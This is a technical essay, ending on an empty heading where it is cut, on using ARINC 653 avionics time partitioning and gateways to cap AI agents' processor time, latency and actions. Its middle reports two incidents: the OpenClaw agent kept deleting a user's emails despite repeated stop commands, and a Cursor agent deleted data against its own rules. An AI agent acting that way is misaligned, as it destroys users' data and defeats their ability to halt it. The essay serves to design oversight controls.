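# ARINC 653 time partitioning as a way to limit the compute, latency and action rate of AI agents

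## What is being limited, and why avionics offers a model

ARINC 653 is a software standard, dating from 1996, that lets several applications share one aircraft computer without interfering with one another. Each application, or partition, has its own memory and its own windows of processor time. Engineers fix these windows before the flight, in a schedule that repeats for as long as the computer runs. If the software in one partition hangs, the operating system takes the processor back when the window ends, and the next partition starts on time.

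AI agents raise a similar problem. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses a step, such as running a program, and receives the result before choosing the next. When many agents share a machine, one that gets stuck or does far too much can use up resources the others need. It can also do damage outside the machine by sending messages or spending money. Would a fixed schedule like those used in avionics prevent these problems?

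ARINC 653 time partitioning largely works as a way to limit an AI agent's processor time. Its fixed schedule puts a firm bound on how long the agent's programs can occupy a processor, which protects the other programs there. It does much less to limit anything else, because the language model usually runs on somebody else's computers, which the schedule does not reach, and an action such as sending an email takes almost no processor time. Limiting model use and actions requires additional mechanisms, mostly programs that stand between the agent and the services it tries to use.

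### From separate computers to shared ones

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as autopilot, engine thrust and flight management. Engineers call this a federated architecture. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a study for NASA and the US aviation regulator, explains that its great advantage is containing faults without being designed to. The functions share very little, so a fault in one has few ways of reaching another.

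This arrangement required many computers. Critical functions have to survive hardware failures, so each needed several copies of its machine, typically four or more for primary flight control, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. Rushby put the total at up to 50 processors among the major functions of a large transport plane. Aviation Today's *Europe's Vision of Future Avionics* (2006) put it at up to 50 systems and 100 processor boxes. Airlines had to power, cool and maintain all of them. Having so many machines added less safety margin than one might expect, because they could not stand in for one another. A single faulty processor could therefore be enough to ground a plane.

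Integrated modular avionics replaced this design, saving weight and equipment by running many functions on a smaller set of common computers. Boeing credited it with taking 2,000 pounds off the electronics of the 787, according to Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2007), though that figure dates from before the plane had flown. The 787's central computing system eliminated more than 100 separate units, and its processors run an operating system that complies with ARINC 653.

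Sharing also removed the protection that separate computers had provided. A faulty function on a shared computer "might monopolize the computer", in Rushby's words, and deny service to all the rest. This can happen through ordinary faults, such as an unusual input that makes a calculation run longer than its allotted time, or a program that gets stuck in a loop. In a federated aircraft, a stuck weather-radar program disables only the weather radar, but on a shared computer with no protection it could also disable the autopilot.

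The second reason for partitioning matters more for agents. Certification rules for aircraft software require evidence in proportion to the harm a failure could do. If a minor program can take processor time that the autopilot needs, its developers must certify it as strictly as the autopilot. Partitioning prevents that interference, so they can certify the minor program to a lower standard. The protection does not depend on trusting the program inside the partition, which is useful when that program is an agent, because nobody can predict in detail which tools a language model will run.

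Rushby's standard for successful partitioning is that software in one partition must have no effect on the behaviour or performance of software in another. For time, this covers how often a partition gets access to a shared resource, how long it waits, how much the timing varies and how long the access lasts. The standard concerns only what partitions do to each other, so a partition that harms something outside the computer while using only its own time still meets it.

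### How an agent runs, and where

OpenAI's coding agent Codex illustrates the agent loop, which one of its engineers describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). A program on the user's machine assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to a model server. Software on the server converts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes, and the model generates new tokens in response. The response is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a program or use a service. The program on the user's machine carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then.

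Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in a file. The first model call produces a tool call to run the tests, and three fail. The second produces two tool calls, to read the code and the test file. The third produces two more, to edit the code and run the tests again, and they pass. The fourth produces a sentence telling the user that the tests pass. The run takes four model calls and five tool calls, on at least two computers.

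Agents with more tools spread the work further:

| Step | Where it usually executes | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling prompts and running the loop | The agent's machine | A little processor time |
| Model call | A remote model server | Tokens, and GPU time on the server |
| Local tool, such as a test suite | The agent's machine | Processor time |
| Local tool that trains or runs a neural network | A GPU (graphics processor), local or rented | GPU time |
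| Web search, email, payment | An outside service | Requests to that service |

These locations can change. Codex works with any server that offers the same programming interface, so the model could run on the user's own hardware. But in the common arrangement, a fixed processor schedule on the agent's machine controls the work in the first and third rows of the table and has little effect on the others. Even Codex's own sandbox covers only its command-line tool, so tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

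Sharma and Shah (2026) reach the same conclusion from operating-system design in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*. An operating system allocates processor time and treats a waiting program as idle. Agents may spend most of their time waiting for tools, remote services or people, so an agent could use unlimited model time while its own machine shows almost no activity. This design argument is not backed by measurements, but it follows quite directly from where the steps execute.

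### Three budgets

"Limiting an agent" can mean at least three different things, and they come in different units.

Compute is the amount of machine work. On an ordinary processor the unit is the processor-second, one core busy for one second, so a test suite that keeps four cores busy for ten seconds uses 40 processor-seconds. GPU-seconds work the same way, though a new GPU does far more work in a second than an old one. For model calls the usual unit is the token. The loop sends the earlier conversation back to the server with every call, so the same text can count once or many times, depending on the counting rule. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a job of three model calls in which the agent's budget falls by 19,000 tokens, because the rule counts only new material. The total input and output for those three calls is 35,820 tokens. A limit of 20,000 tokens would let the job finish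 if only new material counted, but would stop it if all input and output counted.

Latency is the time from a request to its response, in seconds or milliseconds. It can refer to one model call, one tool call or a whole task. For a task whose steps run one after another, the total is a sum over the rounds of the loop:

task latency = Σ (waiting time + model time + tool time)

Bounding the total requires bounding every term, including those that depend on other people's servers. Avionics engineers care about the worst case, whereas operators of online services more often quote an average or a percentile, which is a much weaker promise.

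Action rate is the number of actions per unit of time, where an action is a tool call that changes something outside the agent's own workspace, such as a payment or a sent message. Reading a file does not count. The length of the interval matters because a limit of 60 actions an hour allows all 60 in the first minute, while a limit of one action a minute does not.

An agent can stay within one of these budgets and still exceed another. An agent strictly limited to 1% of one processor core gets 36 processor-seconds an hour. If handing a message to a mail service takes 20 milliseconds of processor time, it can send a thousand emails in that hour using only 20 processor-seconds. Conversely, an agent that reruns a slow test suite all night may use a whole machine and take no action at all.

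Similarly, partitions can have the same share of compute but different latency. A partition that gets 20 milliseconds in every 100 has a fifth of the processor, and a request that arrives just as its window closes waits 80 milliseconds for the next one. If the partition instead gets 200 milliseconds in every second, its share is still a fifth, but the wait can reach 800 milliseconds. Neither schedule makes a difference while an agent waits half a minute for a remote model to respond.

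In Rushby's account, the Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault put garbage on a data bus and a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. Sending a bad command takes hardly any processor time, so a limit on processor time would have done little to prevent the loss. Rushby's remedy is a separate partition that owns the device and checks the commands going to it. The counterpart for agents is a gateway, a program outside the agent through which all its model calls and tool calls must pass.

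### Caps, guarantees and instructions

People often use "limit" or "quota" for both a cap, which is the most an agent may take, and a guarantee, which is the least it will receive when it asks. The difference matters when a machine is busy, because an agent with only a cap may then receive less than the cap allows.

The Linux kernel documentation has precise terms for this. Linux can put processes into groups and control what each group uses. A "limit" in this scheme is a pure cap, and the limits of all the groups may add up to more than the machine has. An administrator can cap three agents at 50% of the same processor, and Linux will accept the setting. When all three are busy, they cannot each have half. An "allocation", by contrast, belongs to one group exclusively, and the kernel should reject any set of allocations that exceeds the supply. For windows on a single processor, the condition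 is

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ ≤ T

where each w is the time that one partition gets per cycle and T is the length of the cycle.

An ARINC 653 window both caps and guarantees a partition's processor time. A partition with 20 milliseconds in every 100 always gets that time, and a timer stops it from taking more. A cap alone is enough to protect other users from a runaway agent. An agent that monitors another system needs the guarantee, because caps on its neighbours leave it time only if they add up to less than the whole machine.

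Either kind of promise is only as reliable as its enforcement. A mechanism outside the agent enforces a hard limit, which holds whether or not the agent cooperates. An instruction in a prompt is text that the model reads and usually follows. Anthropic offers both kinds of control for tokens. Its task budget shows the model a running countdown so that it can pace itself and finish cleanly, but Anthropic describes the budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A separate setting cuts the model off, but it applies to each request separately, and an agent may make hundreds. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can also cap the number of tool-using rounds or the dollars spent, but sets neither cap by default.

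In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent, OpenClaw, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room, which removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Her post, reproduced in Willison (2026), includes a screenshot in which she tells it to stop several times over about three minutes while it continues. She had to run to the computer to halt it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports that hundreds of emails were lost. A gateway that held deletions until Yue approved them would have saved the inbox, but even a tight cap on processor time probably would not have, because the commands in the screenshot are about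 a line each and need very little computation.

In that case the instruction had gone missing, but an instruction can also fail while it is still present. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of cases from the British accountancy body, describes a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor that deleted a user's data. When the user asked why, the agent quoted its own rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what went wrong, but the quotation does show that the rule was available to the model and did not prevent the deletion.

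For this reason, Sharma and Shah treat the model's output as a proposal, which a separate program allows or refuses. They also require the operating system and the network to block every route around that program. An agent that can open its own connection to the mail service can bypass a limit at the gateway.

Hard limits also have weaknesses. They apply regardless of the state of the work, so a cap of two tool-using rounds would have stopped the test-fixing agent after it had read the files but before it changed anything. An agent can also exceed a limit between checks. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) set a spending cap of $0.10 on a market research agent, which stopped at $0.12. The platform checks the total between model requests, so the request that exceeds the cap still finishes. Avilla advises leaving a margin of one request with this kind of cap. A timer in an aircraft computer, by contrast,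 interrupts a program in the middle of a calculation.

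## How an ARINC 653 schedule stops one program overrunning another

The timer that cuts off an aircraft program follows a table that engineers complete before the flight. *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems* (Krodel and Romanski, 2007) describes how a system integrator combines hardware, an operating system and applications from different suppliers and writes configuration tables. These tables set each partition's memory, processor time and connections to other partitions. The operating system loads them at start-up and runs the partitions repeatedly in the listed order.

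One pass through the list is called a major frame. Its length is constant, and each partition's windows start at fixed points within it. A supplement to the standard lets a computer hold several schedules and switch between them when its mode of operation changes. Only one schedule is active at a time, and engineers must design and verify each one in advance.

### A worked schedule

Xen is an open-source hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, and it includes an ARINC 653 scheduler. The Xen Project's *What is the ARINC653 Scheduler?* gives an example with three partitions. Call them A, B and C. They need the processor every 5, 6 and 10 milliseconds, for at most 1, 2 and 3 milliseconds each time. The pattern can repeat only when all three periods line up again, so the major frame is the least common multiple of 5, 6 and 10, which is 30 milliseconds. Several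 schedules would satisfy these needs. This is one of them:

| Partition | Period (ms) | Run time (ms) | Windows in each major frame (ms) | Total (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0–1, 6–7, 10–11, 16–17, 20–21, 26–27 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 1–3, 7–9, 14–16, 18–20, 24–26 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 3–6, 11–14, 21–24 | 9 |
| Unused | | | 9–10, 17–18, 27–30 | 5 |

Each partition gets its full run time in each of its periods. The windows add up to 25 of the 30 milliseconds, or 83% of the processor's time.

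Anyone can check such a table line by line, which is a large part of the case for fixed schedules. The main alternative is to let the operating system choose at run time, usually by giving the highest priority to the task that repeats most often. Rushby cites a classic theorem that this rule meets every deadline if the tasks use no more than 69% of the processor and, among other assumptions, switching between them takes no time. The Xen example uses 83%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee its deadlines. Priorities would still meet them, but showing this takes a separate calculation.

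The table makes scheduling less flexible. A new task that must run ten times a second fits only into a partition that already runs at that rate or a multiple of it. The spacing can also be uneven, as with A, whose windows start alternately 6 and 4 milliseconds apart although its period is 5. This is harmless for most calculations, but Rushby notes that tasks that read sensors or move control surfaces may have to run within a millisecond of their intended time.

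### What happens when a window ends

Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, describes how the operating system switches partitions. When the timer goes off, the operating system saves the current partition's state, looks up which partition comes next, sets the timer for the end of that partition's window and starts the partition.

An interrupted program resumes in its next window from the instruction where it stopped. A long calculation can therefore spread over several windows, and reaching the end of a window does not indicate a fault. Some embedded systems instead restart the partition from a standard state in every window. This avoids restoring the partition's earlier state, but it suits only tasks that always finish within one window.

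This depends on programs being unable to interfere with the timer. Partitions run in a restricted processor mode, in which an ordinary program cannot halt the processor or rewrite the tables that protect the operating system's memory. Rushby describes a failure on the Magellan spacecraft, which had a watchdog timer, a device that intervenes unless the software keeps resetting it. A design fault in the core of the operating system sent a program into a loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog. A program cannot postpone the timer that ends its window in this way, because that timer goes off whatever the program does. Hardware flaws can still defeat the timer. Rushby mentions reports of mass-market processors that an ordinary program could hang, and a hung processor does not always respond to a timer.

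Even after the operating system takes back the processor, the next partition may be unable to work because the interrupted program holds a lock on a device that partition needs. The operating system can break the lock, but this helps little if the program has left the device in an inconsistent state. This gives Rushby another reason, besides checking commands, to have a separate partition manage each shared device.

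Devices can also take time from the wrong partition. Normally a device that needs service interrupts whatever is running. Under a fixed schedule, a button press meant for B must wait for B's next window, and even recording the interrupt takes a little time from the partition running at that moment. An integrator could pad every window to cover the expected number of interrupts, but a broken device might send them constantly. Rushby proposes measures he calls draconian. Either each partition checks its own devices during its own windows, or the operating system blocks interrupts that belong to other partitions.

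Some devices also copy data to and from memory without using the processor. If a partition starts a large copy just before its window closes, the copy continues into the next window and slows the next partition's memory access. Rapita Systems cites this as a case where robust partitioning fails even though only one program runs at a time. The operating system has to stop such transfers when the window ends or prevent them from starting too late. Work sent to a GPU can overrun in a similar way.

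A program in one partition also cannot call a program in another and wait for the answer. If it could, a faulty partition could hold up a healthy one indefinitely. Even without a fault, the caller would have to wait until the other partition had run and its own turn came round again. Partitions therefore send each other messages and continue without waiting for a reply. ARINC 653 provides a sampling mode, in which each new message overwrites the last, and a queuing mode, which keeps them all. Sampling suits sensor readings, where only the latest value matters, and queuing suits commands. A faulty sender could flood a queue, so Rushby recommends a fixed quota on the requests that a partition will accept from each of the others.

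A data bus that connects several computers needs its own protection, because a processor that transmits without stopping, a failure engineers call a babbling idiot, can block all the others. Rushby's remedy is to put a guardian between each processor and the bus. The guardian is a small component with its own clock and copy of the schedule, and it lets the processor transmit only in its allotted time. To reduce cost, one design he describes has the guardian take its time signal from the processor it guards. If that processor's timing is wrong, the guardian's will be too, and the processor can transmit at the wrong moments for a short while before the guardian shuts it off.

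### Deadlines inside a partition

*Beyond Source Compatibility* (Zaeske, Siegl and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of scheduling. The upper layer gives windows to partitions according to the fixed table. Within a window, the lower layer schedules the partition's processes by priority: the ready process with the highest priority runs and interrupts any process of lower priority. The processes in a partition share its memory, much as threads do in an ordinary program.

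Each process also has a time capacity, the maximum time allowed between its release and its completion. Its deadline is the release time plus this capacity. The capacity includes time when other partitions have the processor, so the process may get much less processor time than its capacity. For example, a process with a capacity of 30 milliseconds, in a partition that has the processor for 2 milliseconds of every 10, gets at most 6 milliseconds of processor time before its deadline. A process can request a later deadline through the REPLENISH service. *A Formal Specification of Operating System based on ARINC 653* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) includes this service in its mathematical model of the standard. A process can also have no deadline.

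A missed deadline does count as a fault, and it goes to the health monitor, the part of the operating system that detects faults, responds to them and reports them. According to Krodel and Romanski, the application may contain its own error-handling process to deal with the miss. For faults in general, the configuration tables set out the response in advance:

- ignore the fault
- restart the process
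- restart the whole partition, either warm (which can keep some of its earlier data) or cold
- reset the entire system
- run a special routine that the engineers have written for the purpose

Some of these responses are much more disruptive than others. Restarting a process leaves the rest of its partition running, while a full reset stops every partition on the computer, including the healthy ones.

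Restarting a partition also takes time. *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel* (Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes, 2026) reports an average of 7.9 milliseconds to initialise a partition on a small research operating system, compared with 6.5 milliseconds for an ordinary task on the unmodified version. Once running, programs took practically the same time on both versions. The tests ran in an emulator, on a system that did not yet have time partitioning, so the figures are only a rough guide.

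Time partitioning does not protect processes in the same partition from each other. A high-priority process that never finishes will starve every lower-priority process in its partition, while the other partitions run as usual. A program that supervises an AI agent therefore belongs in a separate partition from the agent's tools.

### How long a piece of work can take

A fixed schedule lets engineers calculate the longest time a piece of work can take. Suppose a partition has one window of length Θ in every cycle of length Π, always at the same point in the cycle, and the work needs C of processor time.

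The worst moment for the work to arrive is just as a window closes. It then waits Π − Θ for the next window, runs for up to Θ, waits Π − Θ again, and so on. The number of windows it needs is C/Θ rounded up to a whole number, written ⌈C/Θ⌉, and in the worst case a full wait comes before each one. Adding the waits to the running time gives

longest time to finish = C + ⌈C/Θ⌉ × (Π − Θ)

If a program has a window of 2 milliseconds in every 10, work that needs 5 milliseconds can take up to 5 + 3 × 8 = 29 milliseconds to finish. This happens when the work arrives at time 0, just as a window closes. It then runs from 8 to 10, from 18 to 20, and from 28 to 29 milliseconds. If at least 1 millisecond of a window is left when the work arrives, it waits through only two gaps and finishes in 21 milliseconds.

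A dedicated processor with a fifth of the speed would take 25 milliseconds, so taking turns adds at most 4 milliseconds here. Shorter cycles bring the bound closer to 25 milliseconds, until the time spent switching partitions becomes significant. The next table shows the bound for the same 5 milliseconds of work at different cycle lengths, with the partition's share kept at a fifth, first if switching takes no time and then if it takes 0.1 milliseconds from every window.

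| Window and cycle (ms) | Bound with free switching (ms) | Bound with 0.1 ms lost per window (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in every 100 | 85 | 85.1 |
| 2 in every 10 | 29 | 29.3 |
| 0.2 in every 1 | 25 | 50 |

In 1999 Rushby thought it would be attractive to repeat the schedule a thousand times a second, because each partition would then behave almost as if it had a slower processor to itself. He wrote that on ordinary processors of the time, switching between partitions that often would have used all of the system's resources. Developers of specialised processors hoped to reach that rate using 5% to 10% of them.

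When the windows are unevenly spaced, the longest gap between them is a safe upper bound on each wait. In the Xen schedule above, partition C has gaps of 5, 7 and 9 milliseconds. Work that is ready at the start of one of C's periods always finishes within 10 milliseconds, but work that arrives at an arbitrary moment can take 12, because it may just miss the window that ends at 24 milliseconds and have to wait for the next one at 33.

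The formula needs two assumptions. One is that C, the worst-case execution time of the work on that hardware, is known. Avionics developers work hard to establish it through analysis and testing, but a command that a language model has just composed usually has no such figure. The window still limits what the command can take from other partitions, but nobody can say in advance when it will finish.

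The other assumption is that nothing else in the partition delays the work. If higher-priority processes can take up to 2 milliseconds before it finishes, the total rises to 7 milliseconds of processor time. That needs four windows, so the bound rises from 29 to 39 milliseconds.

### Why idle windows stay idle

Rushby's "Gold Standard" for a shared computer is that it should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor, devices and communication lines. This gives designers a goal, but it is of little use to a company that has to test its autopilot software, because the ideal system does not exist.

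Requiring that other partitions not affect a program's behaviour or performance solves that problem. Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* credits this requirement to the avionics maker Rockwell Collins. It seems stricter than the comparison with separate computers because it covers ordinary performance as well as faults, although Rushby considered the two very similar for programs that do not communicate. The requirement also lets a supplier test its program on the real computer with the other partitions empty or filled with simple stand-ins. If the requirement holds, the program will run the same way once real and possibly faulty software occupies them. Programs that exchange data need an exception for the messages they are meant to receive, but the simple wording does not include one.

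The same slides include a distinction from a paper by certification authorities. One component is "strictly protected" from another if nothing the other does can affect its operation, and "safely protected" if nothing the other does can affect its safety properties. When AI agents share a machine, operators probably want the second, milder kind of protection in many cases, since a slower test suite is only a nuisance but a monitor that reacts too late could be dangerous.

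The stricter requirement explains why the operating system does not give one partition's unused time to another. If B received the time left over when A finished early, B would run faster when A was idle and slower when A was busy, so A would affect B's performance. Worse, B might pass all its tests with the help of spare time that it would lose whenever A needed it. Xen's scheduler therefore keeps every window fixed whether or not the partition has work to do, which also makes it harder for one partition to learn about another from its timing.

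This wastes a good deal of processor time. In the worked schedule, 5 of every 30 milliseconds are unassigned, and the windows will often be partly idle because each must be long enough for the longest possible run. Rushby reports that worst-case times twice the average were not uncommon on 1990s processors. At that ratio, the 25 milliseconds of windows would hold an average of 12.5 milliseconds of work, leaving the processor idle more than half the time. Citing reduced performance, the Xen Project recommends its ARINC 653 scheduler only where isolation in time is a top priority or where partitions must not learn about each other. Reservations, which guarantee an amount of time without fixing when it occurs, can waste less.

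### Several cores at once

The schedule described so far runs one program at a time. Most current processors have several cores, which run programs simultaneously while sharing much of the hardware around them. Xen's ARINC 653 scheduler does not support running programs on several cores at once. Its developers say that extending the scheduling to more cores would be trivial, but that isolating the partitions would require several techniques that are unnecessary on a single core.

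The difficulty comes from the hardware that the cores share. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If two cores share a cache, a program on one core can push out data belonging to a program on the other, which then has to fetch it again from main memory. Main memory and the internal connections that carry requests to it can handle only a limited number at once, so when several cores make requests together, the hardware queues some of the requests.

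Cores can also delay each other when their programs call the same operating-system service, because one may have to wait for a lock that protects the system's internal data. Ruiz, in *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, limits this delay with a lock that serves the cores in order of arrival. If there are n cores and none holds the lock for longer than H, a core waits at most (n − 1) × H. With four cores and a longest hold of 10 microseconds, that is 30 microseconds. Waits inside the memory hardware are harder to bound because, as Ruiz notes, many arise deep in the chip, where software cannot directly manage them.

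In all these cases, the timer still takes the processor away from a partition with a 2-millisecond window after 2 milliseconds. The cap holds, but the guarantee weakens because the partition gets less done in its window. In the formula, interference makes C larger. If activity on other cores doubled the time needed for the 5-millisecond job, the job would take five windows instead of three, and the bound would rise from 29 milliseconds to 50. The job could then miss a 30-millisecond deadline even though the schedule had not changed.

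The size of the delays depends on the chip and on the neighbouring programs. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), warns that software can take "much longer" to run than it would alone, but gives no general figure. Andersson, Chaki and de Niz (2019), in *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns*, concluded that delays from shared hardware break the isolation techniques then in use. One reason the problem persists, they write, is that makers of general-purpose computers have mainly pursued throughput, the total work done, and the features that raise it tend to make the worst-case running time longer or harder to predict.

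European and American regulators have responded jointly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its version, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*, in 2022, and the American version followed in January 2024. Neither is compulsory, so a manufacturer may show that its system is safe by other means, provided they achieve an equivalent level of safety and the agency approves them.

The guidance centres on what it calls interference channels, the properties of a platform through which programs may interfere with each other. For the most critical software, the FAA expects a manufacturer to:

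- identify the channels that could affect its programs, and verify that its countermeasures work
- allocate the chip's shared resources, and verify that total demand stays within what is available when everything runs
- show that every program still has enough time to finish under those conditions
- detect and contain failures within the chip, perhaps with a "safety net" independent of it

The FAA also adapts the definition of time partitioning to several cores, so that no partition may use more than its allotted execution time, whether the other active cores are all busy or all idle. A manufacturer that has verified this, along with the matching property for memory and other resources, may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, it must run all the other software on the actual chip while testing any program still exposed to interference. The FAA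 considers simulation less likely to reveal errors, because the mechanisms involved are proprietary and hard to reproduce.

Robust partitioning makes changes much cheaper because the supplier of a new weather display, for example, can test it separately. Otherwise, adding the display may mean repeating the timing tests of programs that nobody has changed. Developers of less critical systems can sometimes skip the interference analysis, but then they are not allowed to test programs separately.

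Engineers can reduce interference by dividing the shared cache so that each core has its own part, or by locking chosen data in place so that other programs cannot push it out. Either measure leaves less cache for everything else, so programs may run more slowly on average, but with a steadier worst case. An operating system can also divide memory bandwidth by counting each core's memory requests and pausing any core that uses up its allowance until the next period begins. This is much like a window, except that it limits memory traffic instead of processor time. Lefebvre and colleagues cite research on cache locking and on reducing contention for memory in ARINC 653 systems, and argue that closed commercial products hinder such work because outsiders cannot study or modify them.

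Ruiz, who works for AdaCore, which sells tools for the Ada programming language, keeps each task on one core and handles each device's interrupts on one core. Where the chip allows it, every core also has its own timer. On chips with a single shared timer, a core has to take a lock before it can set an alarm, so cores can delay each other in another way. These rules leave engineers fewer interference channels to analyse, but programs on different cores can still compete for memory.

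Most agents run their tools on ordinary servers, which are far from meeting these conditions. The FAA guidance assumes that each application stays on the cores it received at start-up. It does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs two or more programs at once, because regulators and industry do not yet know enough about it. Servers commonly use multithreading and routinely move programs between cores. Fixed windows on such a machine would reliably cap agents' processor time, but an operator could not assume that an agent would get the same amount of work done in every window.

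### Why compliance is not proof

Rapita Systems quotes this warning from the fifth supplement to the main part of ARINC 653: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning." According to the same passage, the standard does not set out complete hardware and software requirements for partitioning or tell developers how to implement it properly.

ARINC 653 is built around partitioning, but its main purpose is to make applications portable. It defines the services that an operating system offers to applications, such as creating a process, reading the time or sending a message, and how each service should behave. Zaeske and colleagues compare it to POSIX, the standard interface that many general-purpose operating systems share. One part of the standard specifies tests for the required services. These tests can check that a request to send a message works correctly,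 but not how much one program's memory traffic slows another on a particular chip, because that depends on hardware that the standard deliberately leaves open. Rapita Systems adds that the standard was written with single-core processors in mind.

Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023), in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS*, show how much room this leaves. From ARINC 653 and related documents they draw four properties of robust partitioning:

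- a partition cannot corrupt another's code, data or device storage
- it cannot take more than its share of common resources
- a failure in hardware that only one partition uses does not harm the others
- no partition exceeds its processor time, whatever the others are doing

Two systems could both comply with ARINC 653 and still give the same program different worst-case times, even on a single core. One reason is how they handle memory addresses. Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor has to translate into physical ones, and it keeps recent translations in a small table. On some chips used in aircraft, a missing entry causes an interrupt, and the operating system has to fill it in, which can take microseconds or more. A careful estimate of the worst-case time may have to allow for this at every memory access. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov's system prevents these interrupts while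 the program runs by working out the entries in advance and loading a partition's whole set when its window begins. The partition can then use only as many entries as the table has room for. Even a low-end chip with 16 entries has 12 left after the basic needs of the program and the operating system, which Cheptsov and Khoroshilov have found to be enough.

Wang and Zhang report that earlier researchers also found three errors in the standard's text while building mathematical models of partitioned systems. Wang and Zhang's own model covers a single-core processor, and they had not yet proved it correct.

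Certification therefore relies on separate evidence about the finished system. DO-297, an industry guidance document, sets out who must provide each part of that evidence, and the multicore guidance also calls for work on interference. The evidence applies only to the configuration the engineers examined. If a manufacturer later switches on another core or adds another critical program, the FAA expects it to reassess how the multicore guidance applies.

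## Running an agent's tools in fixed windows or under reservations

Fixed windows are hard to size for an agent's tools because usually nobody knows in advance how often or how long the tools will run. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the resource demands of coding agents on an ordinary Linux machine. Its results suggest that fixed windows would cap processor use reliably but leave much of the reserved time unused.

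### What coding agents demand

Zheng and colleagues ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 144 times on software engineering problems from a public benchmark. The agent used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU in 111 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet in the other 33. The median run took about eight minutes. Each run had its own container, an isolated group of processes with its own files, and there was no limit on how much of the machine it could use.

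Average processor use was low, at 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, but it came in bursts, and some peaks passed 175% of a core. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with other agent programs, whose processors were idle more than 80% of the time.

Memory was scarcer than processor time. The agent program used about 185 MB throughout, and tool calls added bursts that lasted a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. The test machine had 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. If an operator reserved peak memory of 2 to 4 GB for every agent, the machine would hold only 32 to 64 agents, which together would use less than 36% of its processor time.

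Time windows don't limit memory use, because a partition that takes 4 GB during its window still holds it after the window closes. A fixed memory allotment, as in ARINC 653, would have to be about 4 GB for the most extreme run, even though that run needs only a small fraction of it nearly all the time.

The demands are also hard to predict. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, a factor of 20. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the times varied (402, 222 and 259 seconds) because the agent wrote a different solution each time. The number of conversation rounds was almost useless for predicting peak memory. The command is a better predictor, since test suites need far more memory than file searches, but still a weak one. Peak memory for shell commands averaged 4 GB in the medical imaging project and 291 MB in a video-streaming one.

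In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent also ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one agent did so 56 times. Memory could build up by as much as 502 MB over these repeats, so a limit high enough for the first attempt might stop a later one.

Zheng and colleagues attribute 55–60% of the elapsed time to work outside the model, but more than half of that work was start-up, mostly preparing the container's files. Tools accounted for only 13–24% of the total, so a faster processor might help less than the 55–60% figure implies. Park and colleagues put the share for tools between 13% and 48%, depending on the agent program and the task. Both studies consist largely of coding and command-line work, and an agent that runs long simulations would presumably keep its processor much busier.

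### Sizing windows for peak or average demand

Suppose an agent waits 35 seconds for its model, runs tests that need 5 seconds on one core, then repeats. With a core to itself, it uses 12.5% of the core's time, close to the average Zheng and colleagues measured with Haiku. An operator could reserve the whole core to cover the peak, 12.5% to match the average, or an amount in between. The table uses the earlier formula for the longest time to finish, assuming one window in every 100 milliseconds and no time lost to switching.

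| Window in every 100 ms | Agents per core | Longest time for the tests | Longest full round | Window time left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (peak) | 1 | 5 s | 40 s | 88% |
| 50 ms | 2 | 10 s | 45 s | 78% |
| 25 ms | 4 | 20 s | 55 s | 64% |
| 12.5 ms (average) | 8 | 40 s | 75 s | 47% |

Windows sized for average demand are idle almost half the time, because the agent cannot use them while it waits for the model. The tests also take eight times as long. A person waiting for the result may object to the delay, but the operator may still prefer small windows, because eight agents with small windows complete more than four times as many rounds per hour as one agent with the whole core.

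In every row, the cap holds whatever the agent does. An agent that runs the same failing tests 56 times still gets 12.5% of the core, and the other seven agents are unaffected, apart from any interference through shared hardware.

The main attraction of reservations is that they can shorten the average test run without lengthening the worst case. If the eight agents can use each other's idle time, with each still guaranteed an eighth of the core, the tests take about 14 seconds on average and the core is busy 82% of the time. These figures come from a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that the agents' waits vary randomly and that the busy agents share the core equally. The worst case is still 40 seconds, when all eight run tests at once.

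### How a reservation works

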